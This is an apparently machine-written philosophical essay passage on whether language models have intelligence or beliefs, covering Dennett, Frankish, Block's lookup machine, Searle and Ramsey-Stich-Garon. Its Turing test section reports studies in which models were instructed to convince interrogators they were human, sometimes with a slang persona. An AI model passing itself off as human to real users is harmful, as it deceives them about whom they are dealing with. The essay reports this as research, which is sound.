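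Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense, even if nobody has found a sentence stored inside it. Beliefs need not exist only in the interpreter's mind on this view, because Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* proposed that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than a complete item-by-item record, whether or not anyone has found that description.

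Suppose someone asks the assistant a thousand different questions and records which day each reply implies the meeting is on. If 960 of the entries are "Tuesday", they can shorten the list to "Tuesday, except in these forty cases" without losing information. The pattern is real even though it has exceptions. If the days were random, no description would be much shorter than the list. Dennett thought that ascribing a belief to a system identifies this kind of pattern in its behaviour.

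### Evidence for intelligence and what constitutes it

People who say that we should judge a language model's intelligence by its outputs may mean that the outputs are only evidence of intelligence, as a positive test is evidence of an infection. Facts about the model's processing could then overturn the verdict, just as a better test may show that the first was misleading. Or they may mean that intelligence consists in producing the right outputs, as winning a two-way race consists in getting a majority of the votes. This second claim is the behavioural criterion, and it implies that nothing could overturn the verdict once all the actual and possible outputs were known.

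In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever internal structure supports it.

Frankish also takes the question to be about what belief is, though with more reservations. He contrasts "deep" theories of belief, which resemble the heavy-duty reading of folk psychology, with "shallow" ones, on which a belief is a disposition of the whole system to respond appropriately. He adopts a shallow theory partly because he thinks people who ascribe beliefs usually assume nothing about the structure of the brain. He also adopts it as a strategy, to give language models the benefit of the doubt and see how far that takes them.

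Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Balzac, and it told him that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that anyone who wanted to visit the town where he married should go there. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these replies without crediting the model with a belief about where Balzac married. In another trial, it said the wedding was in Paris. The replies in the first conversation still fit together, but the belief may have belonged only to that conversation, as Goldstein and Levinstein's idea that each conversation has a different agent would suggest.

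Even with this generous approach, Frankish finds that the models have almost no desires. The intentional stance requires us to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and he sees no need that a language model could meet by informing or comforting anyone. He therefore attributes to it a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player receives text and has to reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation. On this view, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because that was a good move in the game. It wasn't telling Frankish anything, and it never advises, warns or apologises. He calls such models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one basic desire.

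Frankish accepts that if we had only people's words to go on, we might do just as well to interpret them as players of the chat game. He ascribes more desires to people because their words are tied to much else that they do. By the same reasoning, there is more reason to ascribe other desires to an assistant that also books rooms and moves appointments than to a chatbot that only produces text. Frankish could answer that the assistant still has no needs, but he would then be denying it desires because of the kind of thing it is, even where ascribing them would help to predict what it does.

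In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reach the much bolder conclusion that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, "on par with humans". They start from what they regard as a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things has beliefs. They also argue that answering is an action, and that actions involve intentions, which in turn involve goals.

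Cappelen and Dever regard these links as reasonable inferences that strong contrary evidence could defeat, and don't claim that the links follow from the nature of the mind. Someone who accepts the processing criterion can therefore agree with much of their method, since good answers may be evidence that the right kind of process produced them. Their claim that the philosophical answers don't depend on any details of ChatGPT's inner workings is harder to accept, because if outputs are only evidence, a discovery about the workings might be evidence too.

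Critics will also object to the starting point, because saying that ChatGPT "understands" the question already interprets its output. A sceptic will grant only that it produced the word "Paris". Cappelen and Dever reply that people are black boxes too, yet we easily discover their rich mental lives without probing any neurons. But we may see understanding too readily, as ELIZA's users did. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), which discusses their book, accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions.

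Cappelen and Dever also warn against treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, but nobody doubts that they have minds. This is a good reason not to conclude much from a few mistakes. But if good answers make it more likely that a system has a mind, their absence must make it less likely, at least slightly.

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, avoid both claims. They think that we ascribe mental states because it is useful to do so. If we see someone running towards a bus stop, supposing that she wants to catch the bus lets us predict that she will wave to the driver. They hold that whether to ascribe understanding to a language model likewise depends on what we gain by it, and not on whether mental states are "actual properties" of the model. To those who cite Searle's Chinese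 Room, they reply that if a fluent speaker replaced the man with the rules, nobody outside would notice any difference. So critics who say that a machine lacks "real" understanding are relying on something that nobody can observe in other people either.

A follower of Lewis would dispute the last step, because researchers can look inside a network for a state with the right role. Another problem is that there are several kinds of usefulness. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that chatbots that imitate people who have died may console the bereaved. A widow may find comfort in thinking that such a chatbot loves her, even if the thought doesn't help her predict its replies. If her comfort counts, people can be justified in ascriptions that nobody else would accept as true, but if only prediction counts, the view becomes very close to Dennett's. Van Dijk and colleagues do allow that communities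 have different goals. Scientists may reject an ascription that serves everyday users well, because they also want it to fit with their other theories.

Rapaport is the hardest to place. He insists that he is not a behaviourist and that the Turing test was never about what intelligence is, but his statement that intelligence is "in the eye of the beholding judge" sounds like a claim about what it consists in. He compares the test to a television cooking contest, in which a chef may lose because a judge hates blue cheese. The most consistent reading is that he is describing how people decide whether a system is intelligent, which they can do from its outputs alone, without knowing how it works.

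The verdict then depends largely on who is judging. Rapaport calls a judge "credulous" if she has a friendly chat with the system and accepts what it says, and "incredulous" if she is an expert who probes for weaknesses. He thinks language models satisfy credulous judges but, so far, not incredulous ones. He lists eighteen requirements a system must meet to satisfy an incredulous judge, including making its own plans, revising its beliefs and caring about truth, but he allows that models are improving so fast that they may already meet some of them.

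In several items on the list, he criticises the models for lacking an inner part, such as a reasoning module or an explicit store of knowledge. That seems inconsistent with his claim that it doesn't matter how a system passes. But he also says statistical processing would be good enough if it met every requirement, so he may mention the missing parts only to explain why the outputs fall short.

He also draws on Stich and Ravenscroft, comparing external folk psychology to the study of a model's outputs and contrasting it with the study of the model's statistical processing. This is only an analogy, because their distinction between internal and external folk psychology concerns the interpreter, not the model.

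### Recent Turing tests

Jones and Bergen ran a version of the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then chose which was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1 from Meta. They instructed all three models to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, they also told GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops and mostly answers in fewer than five words. They included ELIZA to check whether interrogators could spot a weak opponent. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators took the AI for the human.

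| AI system | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the AI as the human half the time. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people. Jones and Bergen conclude that both models with the persona passed.

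The effect of the persona shows why passing the Turing test is a poor measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5's score doubled when the prompt told it to use slang and not to show much knowledge of the world, but its weights were the same and it had not become twice as intelligent. Jones and Bergen say the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly measure intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some of their most accurate verdicts were based on a witness not knowing something an AI would know.

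Jones and Bergen argue that a model couldn't succeed by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. But a real person who types little may lose to a model with a livelier style, and interrogators cited linguistic style more often than any other type of reason. Some also took ELIZA for a human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant misidentified the language model. They call claims that such models have passed the test "premature". Jones and Bergen point out that this experiment used an older model. The procedure also differed, so it is hard to know which difference explains the result.

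*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a language model. In 36 games, judges reached 17 correct verdicts and 16 incorrect ones, and were undecided in 3. The researchers scored the test by subtracting the incorrect verdicts from the correct ones and dividing by the number of games. The score was 1/36, or about 0.03, where guessing would score 0, and the model met the standard they had set in advance. But 36 games is a small sample, and the spread they report gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.30 to 0.36. At the top of that range, judges would be right more than twice as often as they were wrong, so the experiment can't rule out that they have a real ability to spot the model.

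A short chat samples very few of a system's possible outputs, so these results matter less to the behavioural criterion than they may seem to. A supporter of the criterion can accept that a model passed and still call it unintelligent if it does badly on questions the judges didn't ask.

### Do people assume that others work as they do?

The colleague has never looked inside the user's head, but he knows she is human and may assume that her mind works much as his does. He explains a joke because he gets it, so when she explains one, he infers that she gets it too. If his judgement relies on this assumption, the first premise is misleading, because he has a belief about the mechanism even though he doesn't know it. He can't simply carry that belief over to the assistant, so the same words would then be weaker evidence of intelligence in the assistant than in her.

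One reply is that people credited each other with intelligence long before they knew what the brain did. Aristotle, for example, attributed many of its functions to the heart. The practice therefore doesn't depend on a detailed theory of the mechanism, but it may still depend on the vaguer assumption that other people are like oneself. Aristotle could have assumed this despite being wrong about which organ was responsible.

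Animals are a better test. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) notes that scientists now apply the language of cognition to bees and octopuses, and even to plants and slime moulds, which have no neurons. It interprets this as support for the "cognition thesis", that cognition can emerge from systems with very different structures "if they are arranged appropriately". If the thesis is right, a thinker need not be built like a human. But a supporter of the processing criterion would welcome the condition about arrangement, because it leaves cognitive scientists to find out which arrangements qualify.

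People also sometimes withdraw credit for answers when they learn how the answers were produced. An examiner impressed by a student's answers will change her mind if she discovers that someone was dictating them through an earpiece. The behavioural criterion can explain this because it counts possible outputs as well as actual ones, and without the earpiece the student would have had little to say. The same explanation covers most cheating, but not Ned Block's counterexample, a machine that gives sensible answers in every circumstance by looking them up.

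### Rival interpretations and thermostats

If interpretation helps to settle whether a system is intelligent, the same system might seem intelligent to one observer and not to another. Rapaport's cooking contest suggests this. Dennett's view is less permissive, because he holds that interpreters can be wrong. Someone who wrongly thinks the assistant believes the meeting is on Thursday will expect it to keep Thursday free, and it won't. Frankish adds that people with different interests may look for somewhat different patterns in the same behaviour, and that all of these patterns may be real.

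The implications are less clear when two interpretations predict equally well. Frankish gives an example, though he does not treat it as a problem. We can say that ChatGPT believes Balzac married in Berdychiv, or that it believes the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is good for making moves in the chat game. He suspects that both interpretations would predict the same replies, and that on a shallow theory they would then be two ways of describing the same thing. But the first belief is about a novelist and the second is about a sentence. Critics often say that language models deal only in words and do not grasp what the words are about. On Frankish's view, there may be no fact that could prove these critics right or wrong. Someone who accepts the processing criterion can at least hope that something in the network would decide between the two interpretations.

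The intentional stance may also be too generous. We could say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm and switches the boiler on because it believes the room is cold. Dennett accepts that it may be useful to treat a thermostat this way, but he limits what we may ascribe to it. Since it can't distinguish rooms or boilers from anything else, the most it can believe is that something is too something. He also advises taking the stance only when it gives us predictions we couldn't feasibly get another way. We can predict what a thermostat will do from its design. Frankish argues that this isn't enough for a language model, because we can predict from the design that the reply will be appropriate but not what it will be, and the network is far too complex to predict from physics.

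However, what is feasible depends on who is predicting. A being with enough computing power could predict both the assistant and the user from physics alone. Dennett answered that such a being would miss a real pattern. But the thermostat's behaviour has a pattern too, so on this answer the thermostat again counts as a believer, though of a very minimal kind. Dennett accepted this because he saw no principled line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that we merely find it convenient to treat as having them. The result is less strange for intelligence than for belief, because people already think of intelligence as a matter of degree, and a device with one response to one condition would have about as little of it as possible.

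## Can two systems that answer alike differ in intelligence?

Suppose a user has two calendar assistants that would give the same reply to every message she could send. By the behavioural criterion, if one is intelligent, so is the other. The best-known argument against this is in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block describes a machine that could handle any conversation but, he thinks, has "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

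### The machine that looks up its replies

Block's machine converses by typing for at most an hour, taking turns with a person to type one sentence each. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the replies convincing, they write them as a particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. They then record the conversations they kept on tape.

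A conversation with the machine might go like this:

1. The user types "When is the meeting?"
2. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence: "Tuesday, unless somebody has moved it again."
3. She types "Who would move it?"
4. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth.

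The machine always keeps track of the conversation because each search covers everything both sides have typed so far. It could even joke about the length of the email thread, though its programmers would have come up with the joke, and have a good answer ready when the user asked, "But how many minutes?"

### Why the machine meets the behavioural criterion

Block makes the behavioural view as strong as he can before attacking it. If intelligence were a disposition to answer sensibly, a paralysed person would lack it, and so would someone who thought it wise to seem stupid. He therefore revises the view to define intelligence as a capacity to answer sensibly, whatever the other person says. The paralysed person has this capacity, since she would answer if her muscles worked. Block also leaves out the human judge of the Turing test, because judges can be fooled by a program like ELIZA or be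 unfair to a machine with an odd style. He grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence.

The new definition avoids the usual objections to behaviourism. An actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block offers the lookup machine as an example of something that could appear perfectly intelligent without being so. It has the capacity to answer anything sensibly, so if it isn't intelligent, that capacity is not enough for intelligence.

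Block calls the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it "psychologism". This is the processing criterion applied to intelligence, but Block claims only that some kinds of processing cannot produce intelligence, not that just one kind can. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and whose minds turn out to work very differently from ours. Denying that they are intelligent would be chauvinism, and Block's claim does not commit him to it.

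Block argues that a machine that looks up its answers isn't intelligent, partly because it only echoes other people's intelligence. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but this is no evidence that he is any good at chess. However, Block adds that the machine would be just as stupid if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo. He thinks its basic fault is that its processing is too simple. Intelligence, in his view, needs a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, though he admits that he can't say much more. He compares himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it would make paper clips alive, which doesn't require being able to define life. But without an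 account of richness, Block's argument gives little guidance on harder cases such as a language model.

A supporter of the behavioural criterion could accept that the machine is intelligent. That is consistent, but it means crediting the machine with the wit of the people who wrote its lines before the conversation began.

Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) offers another response. Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He compares it to a suitor who recites love poetry that another man whispers to him. The comparison explains why the words don't seem to be the machine's own, but whether a speaker is reciting or composing depends on where his words come from. If their origin counts as behaviour, two systems that would print exactly the same sentences can behave differently.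 The behavioural criterion, which considers only outputs and how to interpret them, would still be false.

One might also object that the machine has no replies once the hour is over, so it doesn't answer as a person would in every possible case. Block replies that the programmers could prepare it for any fixed length of time, and that people have limits too, since nobody could talk for five hundred years. A critic may insist that a person could go on for ever if she had unlimited memory and never tired, but that is a claim about how her mind works, which is the kind of claim a behaviourist wanted to avoid.

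### How the Chinese Room differs

People often mention Searle's Chinese Room alongside Block's thought experiment because the man in the room also gives good answers without understanding them. But Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues that running a program is never enough for understanding, however elaborate the program is and even if it copies the steps of human thought. Block's argument rules out intelligence only in systems whose processing is too simple. He thinks some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, provided that their inner states cause one another in much the way ours do.

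If researchers find that language models' processing is rich enough, Block's argument no longer applies to them, but Searle's applies however rich the processing is. Critics can answer Searle's only by challenging the argument itself, as the Churchlands did when they said that it nearly assumed its conclusion.

### How big would the table be?

The stored conversations amount to a huge table that pairs each possible conversation so far with a reply. To see how big it would have to be, suppose that a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and consider texts 1,000 tokens long, which is a page or two. Since 50,000 is about 10<sup>4.699</sup>, the number of possible texts is

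50,000<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>4,699</sup>

The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A large language model has perhaps 10<sup>12</sup> parameters. Even if each parameter could store a complete text, the model would hold only one in every 10<sup>4,687</sup> possible texts.

Most of these texts are gibberish, which the table can leave out, but even if only two tokens made sense at each point, there would be 2<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, sensible texts. Block saw this problem and supposed that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which makes 10<sup>1,500</sup> conversations. He also described a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each thing the user might say. If 50 of the hundred sentences are the user's, this machine would need about 10<sup>750</sup> branches,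 which is still far too many to store.

If a real system replies sensibly to a wide range of new messages, it can't be looking up whole conversations. It must have some compact procedure that handles many different messages. *The Mimicry Trap* (Gilestro, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta that takes up about 140 gigabytes. Its training text takes up perhaps 4 to 15 terabytes, some 30 to 100 times as much. Gilestro, a neurobiologist, is careful not to conclude too much from this, because the model may still have memorised particular passages, and file compression programs also exploit regularities in text without understanding any of it.

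Good performance is therefore evidence that a real system has something the lookup machine lacks. Gilestro goes further and says that Block's objection fails because nobody could build the machine. The objection does fail as a reason to think that language models are lookup tables, but Block was asking what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be logically possible. Likewise, a definition of "triangle" that included a four-sided figure would be wrong even if the figure were too large to draw.

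Dennett suggested to Block that the definition could exclude the table. A system would be intelligent if it answered sensibly by a method that didn't use exponentially more memory or computing as the conversation went on. Block replied that this adds a condition on the processing, and so concedes his main point. He also thought the condition unclear. If a system only has to delay the exponential growth for long enough, a table might qualify in a short conversation. If it has to avoid the growth altogether, people might not qualify, since human thought may only delay it.

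The size of the table doesn't matter for another of Block's examples, a computer that works out what someone would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in her body. A longer conversation would need more time but not a bigger machine. Block says that this computer is "arguably" unintelligent and admits that he has only sketched the argument. It is a weaker example than the table, because the calculation would include something corresponding to everything that happens in her brain, and it is far from obvious that none of this is thinking.

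### Memorisation and generalisation

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) suggest first assuming that a language model is a "Blockhead", the usual nickname for Block's machine, and then seeing whether the evidence refutes that assumption. Animal psychologists do something similar when they try to rule out reflexes and simple conditioning before crediting an animal with reasoning.

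Some evidence fits the Blockhead assumption. Neural networks can learn labels that researchers have assigned at random to millions of examples. Since no principle connects the examples to their labels, the networks must have memorised them. Language models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text word for word, as the *New York Times* complained in a lawsuit against OpenAI. If a test question was in the training text, a model's correct answer may show no more understanding than a correct answer from a student who found it online.

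To test for generalisation, researchers need to know exactly what a network was trained on. Millière and Buckner describe a set of artificial commands called SCAN. A network learns to turn "jump twice" into the sequence JUMP JUMP, and researchers then test it on combinations they held back. A network that has learned what "twice" does should handle "twice" after a verb that appeared only alone in training, while one that has merely stored pairs of commands and actions should fail. Early networks did much worse on the new combinations. Later ones, based on the same transformer design as most language models, achieved good to perfect scores after researchers changed the design, the data or the training method. These results show what such networks can learn, but not how a chatbot arrived at any particular answer. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models can regurgitate text but can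 also blend patterns flexibly to produce something new.

Gilestro reports further evidence of generalisation. Nanda and colleagues (2023) followed a small network as it learned a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. The network first memorised the sums, then with more training developed a procedure for calculating them. Feng and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think on 700 open conjectures from a database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. The agent found apparently new solutions to five. Mathematicians checked these solutions, and the researchers searched the agent's reasoning for signs that it had copied someone else's work. Five is a small share of 700, but if the solutions are new, the agent can't have looked them up.

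The user's assistant can't have memorised the date of her meeting either, if she and her colleagues wrote the emails after its training ended. It could still have learned a shortcut from other email threads, such as choosing the first date proposed. That would explain why it said "Tuesday" and missed the move to Thursday. A model can store a complete answer, a rough template for answers or a general method, and may rely on each at different times. It makes more sense to ask how far a particular answer resembles the output of Block's table than whether the whole model resembles the table.

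### Fragile performance

Many critics think they can settle the matter more quickly, because we already know that a language model only predicts the next token. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two strategies for debunking the idea that models have minds. One relies on how easily the models' performance breaks down, and the other on a competing explanation of what causes their behaviour.

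Small changes to a task can make a model fail. According to the fragility argument, a model that really had the ability would cope with these changes, so something else probably explains its earlier successes. For example, in an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave that answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. This looks a lot like Block's machine finding the nearest entry on its tape.

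Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may have an ability and still fail to show it. Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. The mistake is therefore more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make similar slips, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's.

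These replies show that a single failure proves little. But, as with the assistant's inconsistent answers about the meeting, an excuse is useful only if it predicts when the model will do better. If the model fails on "strawberry" because of tokens, it should do better when the user types the letters separately. If it fails on the surgeon riddle because the riddle is too familiar, it should do better on a puzzle with the same logic and an unfamiliar story.

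### A rival causal story

Critics who use the other strategy explain the model's behaviour by its training or mechanism, without mentioning a mind. Some conclude that there is no need to attribute beliefs to the model. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this follows only if such an explanation competes with one that uses beliefs, and is the better of the two.

Explaining a system by its mechanisms often doesn't compete with explaining it by its beliefs and reasoning. Few people think that an account of a person's neurons would rule out her beliefs. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a model can't reason because it predicts tokens. Some predictions call for reasoning, and a model can continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by making the logical inference.

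The explanation in terms of tokens is simpler but not always better, because it fits anything the assistant might say. Attributing a belief about Tuesday to the assistant, by contrast, lets us predict that it will offer Thursday.

Other critics argue that a model's history rules out a mind. Bender and colleagues (2021), who popularised the phrase "stochastic parrots", argued that a model's text expresses no communicative intent, partly because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's intentions while learning to predict what they write, or in later training on human preferences. They also point out that cognitive scientists still disagree about what understanding requires. Their reply answers the claim that models couldn't understand, but it provides no evidence that any model has learned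 to represent intentions.

### Levels of description and role-play

Henry Shevlin, one of Grzankowski's co-authors, distinguishes three views of language models in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026). The views differ over whether the models have mental states and whether it is appropriate to talk as if they do.

| View | Do models have mental states? | Is it appropriate to ascribe them? |
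|---|---|---|
| Mindless machines | No | No |
| Mere roleplayers | No | Yes, much as we do with characters in fiction |
| Minimal cognitive agents | Yes, such as beliefs, desires and intentions | Yes, literally but within limits |

Shevlin argues against the first view using the neuroscientist David Marr's idea that we can describe an information-processing system at several levels. We can say what task it performs, what procedure it uses and what physical parts carry out the procedure. "Next-token prediction" describes a language model's task, and "matrix multiplication" describes its procedure. Neither description makes the other false, and Shevlin sees no reason why either should make a psychological description false.

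Shevlin thinks that some mental words require a particular mechanism. People with aphantasia report having little or no mental imagery, yet they do well on tests in which most people picture an object turning. We say that they manage without imagery, rather than that they have an unusual kind of it, so "imagery" must mean more than success on those tests. Shevlin calls such concepts "deep", and suggests that belief is a "shallow" concept, which depends much less on mechanism. (Frankish used the same words for theories of belief.) If Block is right that at least one mechanism rules out intelligence, then intelligence can't be a completely shallow concept.

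In *Talking about Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan urged caution about applying words like "believes" and "knows" to these systems. Gilestro sees a double standard, since people readily use such words for animals whose workings they understand no better. But there is still good reason for caution, because we learned these words by applying them to people and animals, and they create expectations that a language model may not meet. Someone told that an AI assistant believes the meeting is on Tuesday may expect it to remember this tomorrow, which it might not.

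Shanahan and colleagues later suggested treating a chatbot as if it were playing a role, so that we can use folk psychology to predict it without taking its terms literally. They did not claim that models have no mental states. Shevlin adds that claim to get the "mere roleplayers" view, then raises a problem for it. We can predict an angry character on stage because a real actor means to seem angry. If a language model has no mental states, it cannot mean to seem any particular way, so it is unclear why the character it plays behaves so consistently.

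Block's machine plays Aunt Bertha perfectly, which shows that a character can be consistent without an actor behind it. But the machine's programmers wrote every line in advance. The people who wrote a language model's training text can't have done the same, because the model has room for only a tiny fraction of the conversations it might have. Something in the model must therefore put the replies together. This supports Shevlin's demand for an explanation, though it leaves open whether that something is anything like a belief.

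### The mimicry trap

Gilestro thinks much scepticism about language models follows an old pattern that he calls the mimicry trap. People start out convinced that a certain kind of being can't think, so when it does something that would count as thinking in anyone else, they dismiss it as imitation. He finds the same pattern in the treatment of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman who wrote accomplished poetry in eighteenth-century Boston. Eighteen prominent men questioned her and confirmed that the poems were hers. Thomas Jefferson still refused to call her a poet, and Gilestro thinks no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and is not likening anything in the debate about AI to the wrongs done to enslaved people.

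To separate reasonable sceptics from trapped ones, he asks them what would change their minds. They must name in advance a test that someone could run, and be willing to count the same result as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. He also argues from probability. Suppose a sceptic says that models lack some essence of intelligence, but that we would observe exactly the same things whether they had it or not. If the odds that a model has this essence were one to nine before we saw the evidence, they will still be one to nine afterwards, so no discovery can support the sceptic's view.

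This is a fair complaint about anyone who says "it's only imitation" and can't explain what is missing. It doesn't apply to Block, who explains what the lookup machine lacks and proposes looking inside it to check. Gilestro considers it a warning sign when a critic dismisses good performance because of the process behind it. Block does this with good reason, and Gilestro allows for such cases, since he treats the sign as damning only when critics dismiss performance wholesale on these grounds. He also wants evidence about a model's mechanism to count alongside its behaviour, so he doesn't hold the behavioural criterion.

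The test also does not work well on philosophical arguments. Searle could admit that no performance would change his mind, because he thinks he has shown that running a program is never enough for understanding. The right response is to find the mistake in his argument, if there is one.

### When does the mechanism rule out a mental description?

Some descriptions of a mechanism are too general to rule anything out. Every language model multiplies matrices and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, but so does an untrained network with random weights that produces gibberish. That description therefore can't explain why the assistant says something sensible about Tuesday and the untrained network doesn't. Nor does it show whether the assistant worked out the day from the emails or guessed.

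A more specific description of a system can rule out a mental one if the mental word requires a different kind of process. If engineers opened the assistant and found only a table of stored conversations, they would have good reason to say it wasn't thinking, however sensible its replies were.

A description can also weaken the evidence for a mental state without showing that the state is absent. Shevlin points out that models learn from text in which people constantly talk about their feelings. A model would probably learn to say "I feel happy" whether or not it felt anything, so the sentence is weak evidence that it feels happy. Similarly, when the assistant says "I believe the meeting is on Tuesday", the words "I believe" may only be a common way to begin such a sentence, but "Tuesday" could still depend on something the model has registered about the meeting.

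A researcher could find out by changing the day in the emails to Wednesday and asking again. If the assistant still says "Tuesday", perhaps because many meetings in its training text were on Tuesdays, its answer didn't come from the emails, and the user was wrong to explain it by what the assistant had read. If it says "Wednesday", the researcher can try to trace how the day gets from the emails to the reply. A full account would mention only weights and activations, but it could also be an account of how the assistant comes to believe that the meeting is on Wednesday.

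## Do language models contain states that work like beliefs?

A researcher might trace how the day of the meeting gets from the emails to the assistant's reply, but she would still have to decide whether any of the weights and activations involved amount to a belief. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) described the features people ordinarily take beliefs to have, and argued that one kind of neural network contains nothing with those features.

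### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues think that, according to common sense, beliefs are separate from one another, have meanings, and individually cause other beliefs and behaviour. They call these claims propositional modularity.

Beliefs are separate because a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Separate beliefs may still depend on one another, since Henry could never have had this one without knowing something about cars and keys. The meanings of beliefs matter because common sense uses those meanings to generalise, as in Churchland's law about people who believe that *p* and that if *p* then *q*.

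The claim about causes is the most demanding. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough, but common sense assumes there is still a fact about which one he used. He may have relied only on his belief about the train.

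Most earlier models of memory fitted this picture easily. In one common design, each stored proposition has its own node in a diagram, so a psychologist can delete one node without changing the others and can check which nodes became active when the model answered a question.

### A network trained on sixteen sentences

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, that judges whether sentences are true. Its sixteen input units receive a sentence as a string of ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The input units feed four hidden units, which feed a single output unit. The researchers trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for some sentences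 outside its training set, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

A network of this shape has 68 weights and 5 biases (a bias is a number that a unit adds to its total). As in the berry network, many of these numbers contribute to each answer, and each number helps store many sentences. No single part of the network stores the sentence "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether that sentence helped produce a particular answer.

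They then trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the extra sentence.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because networks usually start training from random weights. Two networks that start differently can end up with different weights throughout, even if they learn the same sentences. Unless A and B started with the same weights, some of the differences between them may have nothing to do with the new sentence about fish. A better test would be to train Network A a little further on that sentence and see what changed. Its other answers would probably shift too, since the new sentence has to be stored in the same weights as the old ones, so this test might well have supported Ramsey and colleagues.

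Ramsey and colleagues also argue that, in common-sense psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur form a natural group about which psychologists can state laws. Indefinitely many networks could store the same information, but in their view these networks would share nothing that a theory of networks could describe.

They conclude that if human memory works like Network A, there are no beliefs, but they do not claim that it does work this way. Someone who is certain that people have beliefs can therefore conclude that human memory must work in some other way. The argument also applies only to networks that spread information widely and whose hidden units have no clear individual meanings. The network must also serve as a rival psychological theory, not just as an account of how the brain carries out the processes that an older theory describes.

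### Where else could the beliefs be?

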